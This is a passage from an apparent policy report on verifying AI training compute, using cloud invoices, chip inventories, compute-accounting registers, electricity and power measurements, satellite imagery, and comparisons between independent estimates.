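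Discounts can instead lead an auditor to underestimate compute, but only if the auditor calculates hours from the amount paid. If a developer paid $20 million at a negotiated price of $2 an hour, it bought 10 million hours. Dividing the payment by a list price of $4 an hour would give only 5 million. Large developers often have private agreements with cloud companies, so the list price may not reflect what they paid.

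One account can also be billed for many jobs. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final training run, once experiments, failed attempts, evaluations and fine-tuning are included. If a project's bills cover 7 million H100-hours, the final run may have used between 1.8 million and 5.8 million of them, or 2.5 × 10^24 to 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Most counting rules include fine-tuning, so the auditor can't discard all the remaining compute. To separate fine-tuning from experiments, the auditor needs the developer's job logs, matched to the invoice by machine and date.

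If a developer rents from several cloud companies, an auditor who sees only one company's invoices will underestimate the total. Heim and colleagues recommend that cloud companies estimate how fast each customer can compute as well as the total compute it uses. A customer that splits a run across companies might stay below a reporting threshold at each one, but it would still need an unusually large number of chips at each. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that cloud companies share information about such customers, as banks do to detect fraud. After a run has finished, an auditor with access to the developer's accounts can look for payments to any cloud company whose invoices are missing.

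### Chips the developer owns

Nobody sends a developer an hourly bill for its own chips. Cottier and colleagues, most of whom work at Epoch AI, instead treat the hardware cost of a run as the value that the chips lose while it lasts. They assume that chips lose about 28% of their value each year as better ones appear. The calculation has two steps:

value at start of run = purchase cost / 10^(0.14 × years since purchase)

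hardware cost of run = value at start × (accelerator-hours / 8,760) × 0.322

The purchase cost includes each chip's share of the server and the network. The researchers add electricity separately. The figure 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.322 is the yearly rate of loss that corresponds to the 0.14 in the first formula.

Suppose each H100 cost $40,000, including its server and network, and the run began a year after the purchase. The value per chip would be about $29,000 when the run started, and each chip would cost about $1.07 an hour to use. The 7.0 million chip-hours needed for 10^25 FLOP would then cost $7.5 million before electricity. This is close to the figure Erben and colleagues quote, but it depends on the assumed purchase price.

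An auditor can reverse the calculation to get hours from a cost, but needs to know how the company calculated that cost. Companies commonly spread the price of equipment evenly over a period they choose. Spreading $40,000 over four years gives $1.14 an hour, while spreading it over six gives $0.76. A charge of $8 million would represent 7.0 million hours at the first rate and 10.5 million at the second. According to 정, the investor Michael Burry has accused large technology companies of choosing overly long periods to inflate their profits. The recent rise in H100 rents conflicts with Cottier and colleagues' assumption that older chips steadily lose value.

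Confusing the hardware's purchase price with the cost of a run leads to much larger errors. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the run cost $40 million, including electricity. The chips had years of use left after training, so converting the full $800 million into chip-hours would make the total 20 times too high.

Published cost estimates like the $40 million are also useless as a check on compute. The researchers calculated that cost from estimated chip-hours, so converting it back only recovers their original estimate. An auditor needs an amount that someone actually paid or entered in the company's accounts.

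### Chip inventories as a ceiling

A list of the chips that a developer had available limits how much compute it could have used. For example, 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation supply:

100,000 × (90 × 86,400) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 = 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

That is enough for one run of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the American threshold, or for thirty runs of 10^25 FLOP. The same chips could also have run thousands of small experiments, or answered users' questions with no training at all, so the inventory alone is not enough to determine how they were used.

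The 40% utilisation in this example is typical, so the result is not a strict upper limit. To rule out a larger run, an auditor has to assume the highest utilisation and the fastest number format plausible for the developer. At 60% of the 8-bit peak, the same chips could supply 9.2 × 10^26 FLOP, three times as much.

Inventories are therefore most useful for small clusters. By the same calculation, 1,000 H100s could supply at most about 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, so a company with no other chips could not have trained a model above the EU's threshold in that time. It could have done so with a few more weeks of training, so the auditor also needs evidence of when the run started and ended.

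Errors in the ceiling can cause a regulator to overlook clusters it should examine. Heim and colleagues say that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. But with a 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s per chip, 60,000 H100s would supply 1.6 × 10^26 operations under the same conditions, and about 38,000 would be enough for 10^26. A regulator that used 60,000 chips as its cutoff would miss clusters with between 38,000 and 60,000.

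For large companies, the compute ceiling implied by a chip inventory is usually far above any single run. Erben and colleagues note that Meta announced it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, more than 21 times as many as it used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Such an inventory can't be used to tell whether a developer used the 3 × 10^25 FLOP a reviewer had approved or 4 × 10^25. The ceiling is more informative if it covers only the cluster where the run took place.

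An inventory also has to match the chips on site. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The defendants allegedly prepared for an inspection by putting manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers on non-working server replicas, according to Avellar and Grunewald. An auditor who counted those replicas would overstate the ceiling for that site and miss the chips running elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check a random sample of serial numbers and test whether the machines work.

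The inspectors also need an accurate list to compare with what they find. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has records of cumulative shipments, not of the chips currently at each site. Only data centres with a special export authorisation have to keep inventory logs and report on them twice a year. Erben and colleagues suggest regulators could fill some of the gaps by requiring chip sellers to disclose large sales. The seller's records would then provide a check on the buyer's list.

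### Compute accounting

An inventory is much more informative when the operator can explain what each chip was doing. Heim and colleagues introduced the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much compute a customer used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) later used it for a stricter procedure, in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. An auditor can use the same register to look for work missing from a declared total.

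Take a cluster of 20,000 H100s over 90 days, which has 43.2 million chip-hours available. The operator might account for them like this:

| Activity | H100-hours |
|---|---|
| The declared training run | 30.0 million |
| Experiments and evaluations | 6.0 million |
| Answering users' questions | 3.0 million |
| Repairs and idle time | 2.0 million |
| Unexplained | 2.2 million |
| Total available | 43.2 million |

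At 40% utilisation, the declared run used 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the rest of the register is correct, the developer could have left out at most the compute from the unexplained hours, which is 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP at the same utilisation, or about 7% of the declared run.

A dishonest operator could instead mislabel the hours. If the 6 million hours of "experiments" were really part of the run, they would add 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP to its total without changing the unexplained remainder. The auditor therefore has to check the declared jobs as well as the remainder. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning parts of these jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, to see whether the declared code and data produce the recorded results.

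The operator could also hide work by claiming that an honestly labelled job took longer than it did. Suppose the 30-million-hour run reached 50% utilisation, not the 40% the operator reported. The same number of operations would have taken only 24 million hours. The operator could then use the other 6 million hours, which the register assigned to the declared run, for an undeclared run of 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP at 50% utilisation, which is above the EU's threshold.

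To detect this, the auditor needs to know how fast the declared job could have run on that cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an unsolved research problem. The task is to estimate the best achievable utilisation, and the power use that would go with it, from a workload and a description of the cluster. The paper's version of compute accounting uses sensors such as power meters to estimate the cluster's total work, then compares that with the declared jobs. It is meant for governments that expect each other to cheat. Most of the technology is unbuilt or untested, and Scher and Thiergart expect that making the methods reliable against such opponents will be hard.

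A domestic auditor has an easier task because the register, the cloud company's invoice and the chip counters described in the previous section come from different systems, and a false entry would have to match all of them. The main requirement is that the operator record each job's purpose when it runs, because nobody can reliably label millions of chip-hours from memory a year later.

### What cloud companies record and who can see it

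Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies and studied others' privacy policies to find out what they record about their customers.

| Record | Do cloud companies keep it? | Use in reconstructing a run |
|---|---|---|
| Machines rented and hours | Yes, for billing | Accelerator-hours |
| Power use and network traffic in the cluster | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the chips were busy and working together |
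| Activity of each chip and its memory | Some do | Utilisation |
| Code, training data and settings | No; cloud companies normally can't inspect them | Identifying the model and counting operations from its design |

These records may show what kind of work a customer was doing as well as how much. In one set of experiments, software using only data on chip activity distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. But the researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves under fairly uniform conditions, and Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high for reports to a regulator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work.

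Ansari rates billing records as "currently deployable" for monitoring, the highest of four grades, because the billing systems already exist. The rating applies to one cloud company at a time. The records don't cover chips that developers own, and no system combines records from different companies.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies use these records to report each customer's total FLOP twice a year. The company would add up all the customer's jobs and check the sum against the hours it billed. If it had not measured utilisation, it could use a default value, but the total would then contain no more information than the hours. It could also be badly wrong, as it would be for Beam with a default of 40%.

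In the EU, the Commission can get an invoice most easily by using its power to demand documents from the developer. Erben and colleagues say it is unclear whether the AI Act gives the Commission any authority over the cloud company, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where it would need help from other governments. They suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies for records as proof of compliance. A developer with nothing to hide would have a reason to do this, but the Commission couldn't assume that a developer who declined was hiding something.

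The United States briefly moved towards mandatory reporting. A 2023 executive order required American cloud companies to report when foreign customers trained very large models, but not when domestic customers did. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Avellar and Grunewald say that US export rules did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud as of July 2026, although a bill in Congress would allow such regulation.

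Heim and colleagues expect legal disputes over sending reports on cloud customers across borders, since the EU's highest court has twice struck down agreements for transferring personal data to the United States. They also doubt that cloud companies are always independent of the developers they would report on. Google trains models in its own data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon have close financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. When a cloud company profits from a developer's success, both may benefit from underreporting compute, so an auditor should look for confirmation from someone else.

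### Reconstructing a large OpenAI run

Outsiders can make an estimate without any of these records, as Epoch AI did for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. For most OpenAI models, Epoch AI estimated the training compute first and then calculated the cost, but for GPT-4.5 it started from the hardware because it had better evidence about the cluster and the length of the run than about the number of operations. It identified the cluster as a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and judged its size from satellite images and another organisation's estimate. It thought training probably began in May 2024 and ended in September.

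The first two rows below are Epoch AI's 10th and 90th percentiles, and the others follow from them.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| H100s in the cluster | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 |
| H100-hours | 86 million | 396 million |
| Cost at $1.50 (low) or $3 (high) per hour | $130 million | $1.2 billion |
| Training compute at 40% utilisation | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP |

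The compute range is wider than the evidence implies because its low end combines only low estimates and its high end only high ones. If errors in the cluster size and the duration are independent, the equivalent range is about 1.5 × 10^26 to 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, with a central estimate of 2.6 × 10^26.

All of these values are above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but they assume 40% utilisation. The central estimate would fall below the threshold if utilisation over the whole period was under about 15%. That would be unusually low, although Beam's was lower. GPT-4.5 therefore probably took more than 10^26 FLOP, but the evidence is too weak to determine whether it exceeded a planned size of, say, 2 × 10^26.

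OpenAI's reported spending provides another ceiling. The company spent about $3 billion on training compute in 2024, according to documents that investors received that September, which included projections for the end of the year. It also reported $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, making the full research cost $2 billion. It combined the two amounts, for a total of about $5 billion, because it didn't know how OpenAI separated training from research.

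At $2 an hour, the $3 billion for training would pay for 1.5 billion H100-hours, or 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP at 40% utilisation, which is eight times the central estimate for GPT-4.5. The money also paid for OpenAI's other models, and we can't tell from the total how much went to each. A GPT-4.5 run three times as large as the high estimate in the table would still have fitted within the training budget.

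## Checking against electricity use

The utility that supplies a data centre keeps its own record of how much electricity the site uses. An auditor can estimate training compute from that record by subtracting the electricity that didn't reach the chips, converting the rest to accelerator-hours, and applying the hardware formula. Each step adds an assumption, so the result is usually less precise than an estimate from job logs. But a developer that understated its chip-hours would have trouble altering the utility's record to match.

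### From a meter reading to FLOP

A data centre's main meter records the electricity used for cooling, lighting and power conversion as well as for computing. Operators measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total electricity use divided by the part that reaches its computers. At a PUE of 1.25, a fifth of the electricity goes to overhead. The rest powers the accelerators and other server parts, such as ordinary processors, memory and fans. The server overhead is the whole server's power divided by that of its accelerators.

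With energy in kilowatt-hours and power in kilowatts, the conversion is:

accelerator-hours = metered energy / (PUE × server overhead × power per chip)

The hardware formula then converts the accelerator-hours to FLOP.

For its database of AI models, Epoch AI uses a PUE of 1.08 for 2025 and a server overhead of 1.82. The overhead comes from an NVIDIA server with a rated power of 10.2 kW, which holds eight H100s rated at 700 watts each. At 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes 7.02 million H100-hours, so the electricity needed is:

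7.02 million × 0.7 × 1.82 × 1.08 = 9.7 million kWh

That is roughly 10 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Epoch AI's *Methodology* for a separate database of data centres applies a factor of 1.14 to account for computing equipment outside the AI servers, which would raise the figure to 11 GWh.

A run that uses 9.7 GWh over 90 days draws about 4.5 megawatts (MW) on average. At a site that draws 100 MW, the run would use less than 5% of the electricity, so the main meter would be of little use without separate readings for the cluster. Readings taken closer to the chips also require fewer assumptions. A meter on the server racks makes the PUE unnecessary, and Baker and colleagues note that measuring only the chips' power avoids the complications of other equipment.

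### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts with a meter reading of 10 GWh and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | New value | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | PUE of 1.08, rated power, 40% of the 16-bit peak | 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP |
| PUE | 1.44 | 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Server power | 7.79 kW, as measured, instead of the rated 10.2 kW | 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Utilisation | 20% | 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
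| Utilisation | 60% | 1.55 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Number format | 40% of the 8-bit peak | 2.07 × 10^25 FLOP |

Utilisation and number format matter most, as in any hardware estimate. The PUE of 1.44 is an industry average for data centres of at least 30 MW, which Epoch AI takes from the Uptime Institute. Google's data centres averaged 1.09 in 2025. An auditor with the operator's records can usually use a measured PUE instead, preferably from the months of the run, because cooling takes more electricity in hot weather.

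Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Carbon*, a study of emissions from training open models, combine independent errors by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root. Suppose the PUE could be wrong by 10%, the server power by 11% and the utilisation by 25%, which is the usual range of 30–50% around a midpoint of 40%. The combined error is:

√(0.10² + 0.11² + 0.25²) = 0.29, or 29%

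Knowing the PUE exactly would reduce this only to 27%, while halving the error in utilisation would reduce it to 19%.

Two training runs that need about the same compute can use very different amounts of electricity. For *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) trained the same image classifier twice on a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory, changing only the number of images in each batch. Both runs went through the data 200 times, so they needed about the same number of operations, but the run with small batches used 123 kWh and the run with large batches used 30 kWh. The server drew less power with small batches, but training took five times as long. An auditor who assumed the same utilisation for both runs would have estimated four times as much compute for the small-batch run. Developers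 of large language models have strong financial reasons to avoid such inefficient settings, so electricity use per operation should vary less between their runs.

Electricity use is a loose guide to total compute partly because arithmetic uses so little of it. According to *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026), a 16-bit multiplication takes about 210 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules) on a chip made with 7-nanometre technology, and a 16-bit addition takes about 110. At those rates, 10^25 operations, half of each kind, would use 0.44 GWh, less than a tenth of the 4.9 GWh that the H100s in the example would use at their rated power. Much of the rest goes to moving numbers between memory and the arithmetic units, and the amount moved depends on the software and batch size as well as the number of operations.

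The same operation can take different amounts of power depending on the numbers involved. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites an earlier test in which an A100, the chip that preceded the H100, drew 67% more power when multiplying matrices of random values than matrices of the same size with fixed values. An auditor measuring a chip's energy per operation should therefore use realistic training data.

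### Rated and measured power

A server's rated power is a maximum that engineers use to plan cables and cooling, and training uses less. Latif's team measured a median of 7.92 kW while training a language model on the server rated at 10.2 kW. Even a test designed to push every component to its limit reached only 8.48 kW. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined these measurements with public data from clusters of up to 64 similar servers. No workload averaged more than 7.79 kW per server, or 76% of the rating.

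Assuming rated power makes estimates of electricity use from chip-hours too high and estimates of compute from electricity use too low. At 7.79 kW per server, a run of 10^25 FLOP uses 7.4 GWh. An auditor with a meter reading of 7.4 GWh who assumed rated power would estimate 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP and wrongly conclude that the run was below the EU's threshold.

Newkirk's team fitted a model that predicts a server's power from the amount of computation in each training step. Its estimates of energy use were wrong by about 11% on average, compared with 37% for estimates based on the server's rated power and 27% for estimates based on the rated power of the chips alone. On four workloads not used to build the model, the average error was about 5%. These results are encouraging, but the largest cluster in the data had 512 chips, and runs near the legal thresholds use thousands.

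The researchers use their model to estimate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s training for 90 days would use 49 GWh, compared with 68 GWh at rated power. Converting the 49 GWh to chip-hours with Epoch AI's factors gives 35.6 million, 18% below the 43.2 million available. The true shortfall may be larger, because the researchers multiply by a PUE of 1.1 and then add 10% for losses in power conversion and switching, although their definition of PUE already includes losses in power distribution. Without the extra 10%, the estimate would be about 43 GWh, and the same conversion would give 31.5 million chip-hours, 27% too few.

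Electricity use does have one advantage over a cloud invoice, because machines use much less electricity when idle. The Brookhaven server drew 1.86 kW when idle, less than a quarter of what it drew in training. The developer in the previous section reserved chips for 90 days and trained for 60. An estimate from the billed hours would be 50% too high, while one from electricity would be only about 12% too high.

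Some developers publish figures for energy use or carbon emissions, which an outsider might try to convert into compute. Wang and colleagues tested the reverse calculation, from compute to emissions, on 292 models with disclosed emissions. After they removed unreliable disclosures and the most extreme errors, about 74% of their estimates were within a factor of two of the disclosed figure and 82% were within a factor of three. Some of the error comes from uncertainty about how much carbon each region's power stations emit, so converting between compute and energy alone may be more accurate.

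Many disclosed figures aren't independent evidence, however. Newkirk and colleagues report that Meta calculates the emissions of its Llama models by multiplying chip-hours by the chips' rated power, so converting the emissions figures back would only recover the chip-hours.

### An experiment with two GPUs

An auditor who can record the chips' power throughout a run may be able to estimate its compute without knowing the accelerator-hours. Baker and colleagues describe multiplying the energy used by the number of operations the chips perform per unit of energy. They warn that this efficiency is hard to determine because it varies with the chips' power use, temperature and wear. One solution is to calibrate the estimate by running training jobs with known operation counts on the same chips and recording how much energy each uses.

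In 2026, a researcher tried this with two connected NVIDIA V100s. A script imitated language-model training, using made-up tokens and many combinations of model size, sequence length and batch size. The researcher kept the 88 workloads that held both chips busy at least 80% of the time and ran each one ten times. Monitoring software recorded the chips' power, the activity of their memory and the traffic between them, but had no access to the training code. A separate program calculated the correct number of operations for each workload from the sizes of the matrices.

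The researcher calibrated the estimates on a random two-thirds of the workloads, tested them on the remaining third, and repeated this for 200 random splits.

| Method of estimation | Median error on workloads not used for calibration |
|---|---|
| Linear formula with power, memory activity and traffic | 15.1% |
| Linear formula with power only | 12.9% |
| Small neural network with all three signals and running time | 10.4% |

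The linear estimate was slightly more accurate with power alone than with all three signals. This helps auditors, because power is much easier to measure from outside a server than memory activity. But the best result used all three signals, and half of its errors were larger than 10.4%.

The experiment shows that calibration can work, but not how well it would work on a real run. The V100 dates from 2017, and the researcher used only 16-bit arithmetic, so the test avoided the uncertainty about number formats that can double an estimate today. The test also used only two chips, so it didn't include the delays that occur when thousands of chips in a large network wait for one another. All the workloads came from the same script, so the calibration jobs closely resembled the test jobs. An auditor wouldn't usually know that a developer's run was so similar to the calibration jobs. The power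 readings came from sensors on the chips and excluded the rest of the server and the cooling, which a facility meter would include.

The error grows further when an operator tries to deceive the auditor. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, concluded from measurements on A100s that power readings alone constrain total compute only weakly in that case.

Recomputation also uses electricity, but the Commission's rule excludes it from the compute total. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. An auditor has to find out how much recomputation the developer did before comparing an estimate based on electricity use with a total calculated under that rule.

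### When power follows utilisation

If a chip's utilisation determined its power draw, an auditor could estimate utilisation from power readings instead of assuming 40%. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (Enskat and Wiesner, August 2026) tests how closely utilisation (MFU) and power are related, using almost 3,000 single-GPU training jobs on six types of GPU. The jobs covered three families of models, three number formats, seven batch sizes and two sequence lengths. For each type of GPU, the paper fits a straight line that predicts power from MFU.

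On five of the six GPUs, MFU explained between 68% and 84% of the variation in power. On the sixth, NVIDIA's L4, a low-power chip that draws almost as much power when idle as when busy, it explained 37%. The average error in predicted power ranged from 3.5% to 13.7%. Each type of GPU needed its own line because a percentage point of MFU represents more arithmetic on a faster chip. Fitting a separate line for each combination of GPU, number format and batch size reduced the error to about 1%, but the researchers measured this on the same data they used for fitting.

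Enskat and Wiesner wanted to predict power from MFU to help engineers simulate new clusters. An auditor needs to estimate MFU from power, which produces larger errors. The typical error in predicted power was 11%, or about 34 watts at the 307 watts the A100 averaged with the largest batches. Each percentage point of MFU added about 4.5 watts on that chip, so an error of 34 watts corresponds to about 7.5 percentage points of MFU, more than a quarter of the 28% it averaged with those batches. An auditor who knew the number format and batch size could make a much better estimate, but would have to get both from the developer.

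The relation holds only when arithmetic limits the speed of the work. A chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory before using them. With a large batch, it uses each parameter for many tokens, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. With a batch of one sequence, those units are idle most of the time while the chip fetches data, but the memory and the rest of the chip still draw power. When Enskat and Wiesner reduced the batch on the A100 from 128 sequences to one, the chip's MFU fell from 28.1% to 0.4%, but its power fell only from 307 to 189 watts. It therefore did roughly 40 times less arithmetic per joule.

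Developers normally pre-train large models with large batches, so the relation should hold for pre-training. Reinforcement learning is harder to check this way because memory speed often limits chips when they generate answers. Power readings would therefore probably not have resolved the uncertainty about that stage of Beam's training. The study also didn't cover communication between chips, which uses power without adding to MFU.

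### Measuring compute and detecting training

Power readings can also show whether training took place. During training, all the chips in a cluster typically calculate at the same time and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together, often about once a second. Newkirk and colleagues saw this pattern in servers training language models. Chips that answer users' questions receive requests at irregular times, so they don't share this rhythm. An auditor can look for the rhythm without knowing how much energy the chips use per operation.

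According to Ansari, a facility's total power use alone is not enough to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. More frequent readings may help. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a facility's meter and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Detecting a run would give an auditor its start and end dates, and therefore the part of the electricity record to convert to compute. The auditor would still need to estimate the total, because power use could fluctuate in the same rhythm during a run of 10^25 FLOP and one of 10^26.

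### Satellite images and grid connections

Outsiders rarely see meter readings, but they can often estimate how much power a site could use. Large AI data centres have cooling equipment outside the building, and high-resolution satellite images show the number and size of its fans. Epoch AI has fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and uses it to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. Nearly all the electricity that computers use becomes heat, so this gives an estimate of the site's IT power, the power available for its computing equipment.

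The specifications suggest that a site's true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. In practice, the errors have been smaller. When Epoch AI could compare its estimates with another figure, such as one based on the number of chips, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI had adjusted the model using some of the same data, so the errors may be larger for new sites. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

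Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated the site's power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. Some Amazon data centres have no visible fans. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes its estimates harder to reproduce.

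Grid connections and permits provide a check on a site's power capacity. A site's substation limits how much power it can take from the grid, and air-quality permits list the capacity of its backup generators, which operators often size to cover the whole site. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared estimates from six sources, including substations, gas turbines, cooling equipment and company statements. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

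An advertised capacity is less reliable. One electricity planner told Newkirk and colleagues that the biggest difficulty with AI facilities was not knowing how much power a site described as "100 MW" would use. The figure may include buildings that don't exist yet. It may also refer to the rated power of the servers, in which case they would probably draw no more than about 76 MW during training.

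Suppose a satellite image suggests that a site has 100 MW of IT power, and the auditor knows that it holds H100s. Using rated power and Epoch AI's overheads, the number of chips is:

100,000 / (0.7 × 1.82 × 1.14) = about 69,000

At 40% utilisation, they could supply 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If the IT power is known to within a factor of 1.4, the range is 1.5 × 10^26 to 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The uncertainty is larger if the auditor doesn't know the type of chip. The site could therefore have hosted a run above the American threshold, but the estimate can't establish whether it did because, like a chip inventory, it only gives an upper limit.

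A series of satellite images can also help with dates by showing when builders finished a roof or installed the cooling. Thermal images from drones can show whether a building is in operation. If a developer says it trained a model at a site in March but the cooling equipment arrived in May, the developer's account is wrong. Images are less useful for identifying who was using a site, because AI companies often rent capacity under secret agreements.

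Many sites are also missing from the public record. Epoch AI's database covers 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. In December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database included 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. A developer could therefore have trained a large model at a site that Epoch AI has not yet found.

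## What it shows when the estimates agree or disagree

An auditor with good access can estimate a run's compute from an operation count, the hardware use recorded in job logs, and invoices or electricity use. If these estimates all come close to the total that the developer declared, their agreement can be strong evidence for that total or no evidence at all, depending on where the inputs came from.

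### The argument from agreement

The argument that agreement supports a declared total has three premises:

1. The estimates cover the same operations as the declared total.
2. Each estimate is accurate enough that a false total would leave a visible gap.
3. The estimates are independent, so an error in one would not produce a matching error in the others.

If all three hold, the declared total is probably right, because a false total could match only if several unrelated errors happened to be the same size.

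Estimates often cover different operations unless the auditor adjusts them. A hardware estimate includes recomputation, which the Commission excludes, and misses the operations used to generate synthetic data on other chips. Two estimates can therefore differ even when both are correct. Incorrect estimates can also match if the number of extra operations in one happens to equal the number it leaves out.

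How accurate an estimate needs to be depends on how much the developer misreported. A hardware estimate that assumes 30–50% utilisation could expose a developer that declared only a tenth of the compute it used. But if the developer declared 3 × 10^25 FLOP and used 4 × 10^25, both totals would fall within the estimate's range.

Independence matters most, and Bayes' rule shows why:

odds after agreement = odds before × (chance of agreement if the total is true / chance of agreement if it is false)

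Suppose an honest developer's two estimates agree nine times in ten. If a dishonest developer declares only a third of its tokens and uses that false number in both estimates, they also agree nine times in ten. The likelihood ratio is 1, so agreement doesn't help the auditor distinguish the two developers. If the second estimate instead uses someone else's records and would match the false total only one time in twenty, the ratio is 18, and agreement is strong evidence of honesty.

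The next table shows which inputs the estimates share.

| Estimates compared | Shared inputs | Sources of the other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Operation count; hardware estimate with reported MFU | Parameters and tokens (the rest cancels out) | None |
| Operation count; hardware estimate with assumed utilisation | None | Developer for parameters, tokens and hours; auditor for utilisation |
| Operation count; hardware estimate from chip counters | The division of work between number formats | Developer, but from separate systems |
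| Job logs; cloud invoices | Utilisation, peak speed and number format | Developer for the logs; cloud company for the invoices |
| Job logs; metered electricity | Utilisation, peak speed and number format | Developer for the logs; utility for the meter readings |
| Job logs; energy figure calculated from chip-hours | Hours, utilisation, peak speed and number format | Developer or chip maker for the power per chip |
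| Operation count; estimate from test scores | None from the run's records | Developer for the count; whoever ran the tests |

Job logs, invoices and electricity readings all measure accelerator-hours. If they agree, the auditor can be confident about the hours, but still has to multiply them by the same utilisation and peak speed to get the total. If the assumed utilisation is twice the true one, all three totals will be twice the true figure. The three therefore count as one estimate of the total, and an operation count would provide a second.

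Comparing a company's own records is a good way to find honest mistakes, because a bug that makes the data loader miscount tokens won't change the hours in the scheduler's log. It is much less effective against a developer that falsifies its records, so Erben and colleagues suggest adding estimates from energy use and from cloud companies' data.

### How closely the two main methods agree

Erben and colleagues compared operation counts and hardware estimates for 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough for both. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. A regression between them had an R² of 0.897, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The researchers conclude that the methods give similar results when all the information is available.

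The gaps can be larger than these figures suggest. One standard deviation above the average is a factor of 2.1. A high R² is also easy to get when the models differ greatly in size, because even poor estimates are enough to distinguish a very large run from a small one. If the regression used logarithms and the models' compute had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, an R² of 0.897 would leave a typical error of 10^√(1 − 0.897), also a factor of 2.1.

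The sample may also make the methods look more accurate than they are. Developers that disclose everything have little to hide, so the comparison can't test the methods on false figures. And if any of the 23 hardware estimates used an MFU reported by the developer, it would have matched the operation count automatically.

The methods can differ by more than a factor of two, as they do for several of the Llama models discussed below. Erben and colleagues also write that they differ by at most a factor of two, citing Epoch AI's guide to estimating compute, but Epoch AI compared only "a few models". It found no gap above 1.7, and says in a footnote that the estimates "tend to be" within a factor of two of each other.

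The researchers propose that regulators combine the two estimates using the geometric mean, √(a × b), but their annex recommends the harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b). When the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the choice hardly matters, since the two means are 1.18 and 1.17 times the lower estimate. The researchers say averaging reduces the difference to about 20%, but that is the distance from the average to either estimate, not the error in the average. If the operation count is right and the hardware estimate is 40% too high because someone guessed the utilisation badly, the geometric mean is 18% too high.

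They also suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. They explain that smaller gaps are harder to attribute to fraud because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. But a tenfold threshold is too lenient to catch most underreporting. A developer that declared 5 × 10^24 FLOP for a run of 2 × 10^25 would avoid the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and an accurate hardware estimate would reveal only a fourfold gap. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers say that a significant divergence could trigger closer examination, which is a better use of the comparison. A threefold gap, for example, would justify asking for the chip counters but not accusing anyone.

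### Which estimate to prefer

Epoch AI prefers operation counts but suggests making both estimates as a sanity check. The Frontier Model Forum also calls the formula approach "more precise and often preferable", but accepts hardware estimates for a first assessment. The hardware method, as the Forum describes it, multiplies chip-days by peak speed without allowing for utilisation, which would typically give two or three times the true total. It is therefore mainly useful for ruling out models far below a threshold.

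Erben and colleagues primarily recommend the hardware method for regulation. They argue that it is simple, works the same way for every training technique, and doesn't require developers to reveal the design of their models or the size of their data sets. Cloud companies could also help verify rough hardware figures, while token counts are usually known only to the developer.

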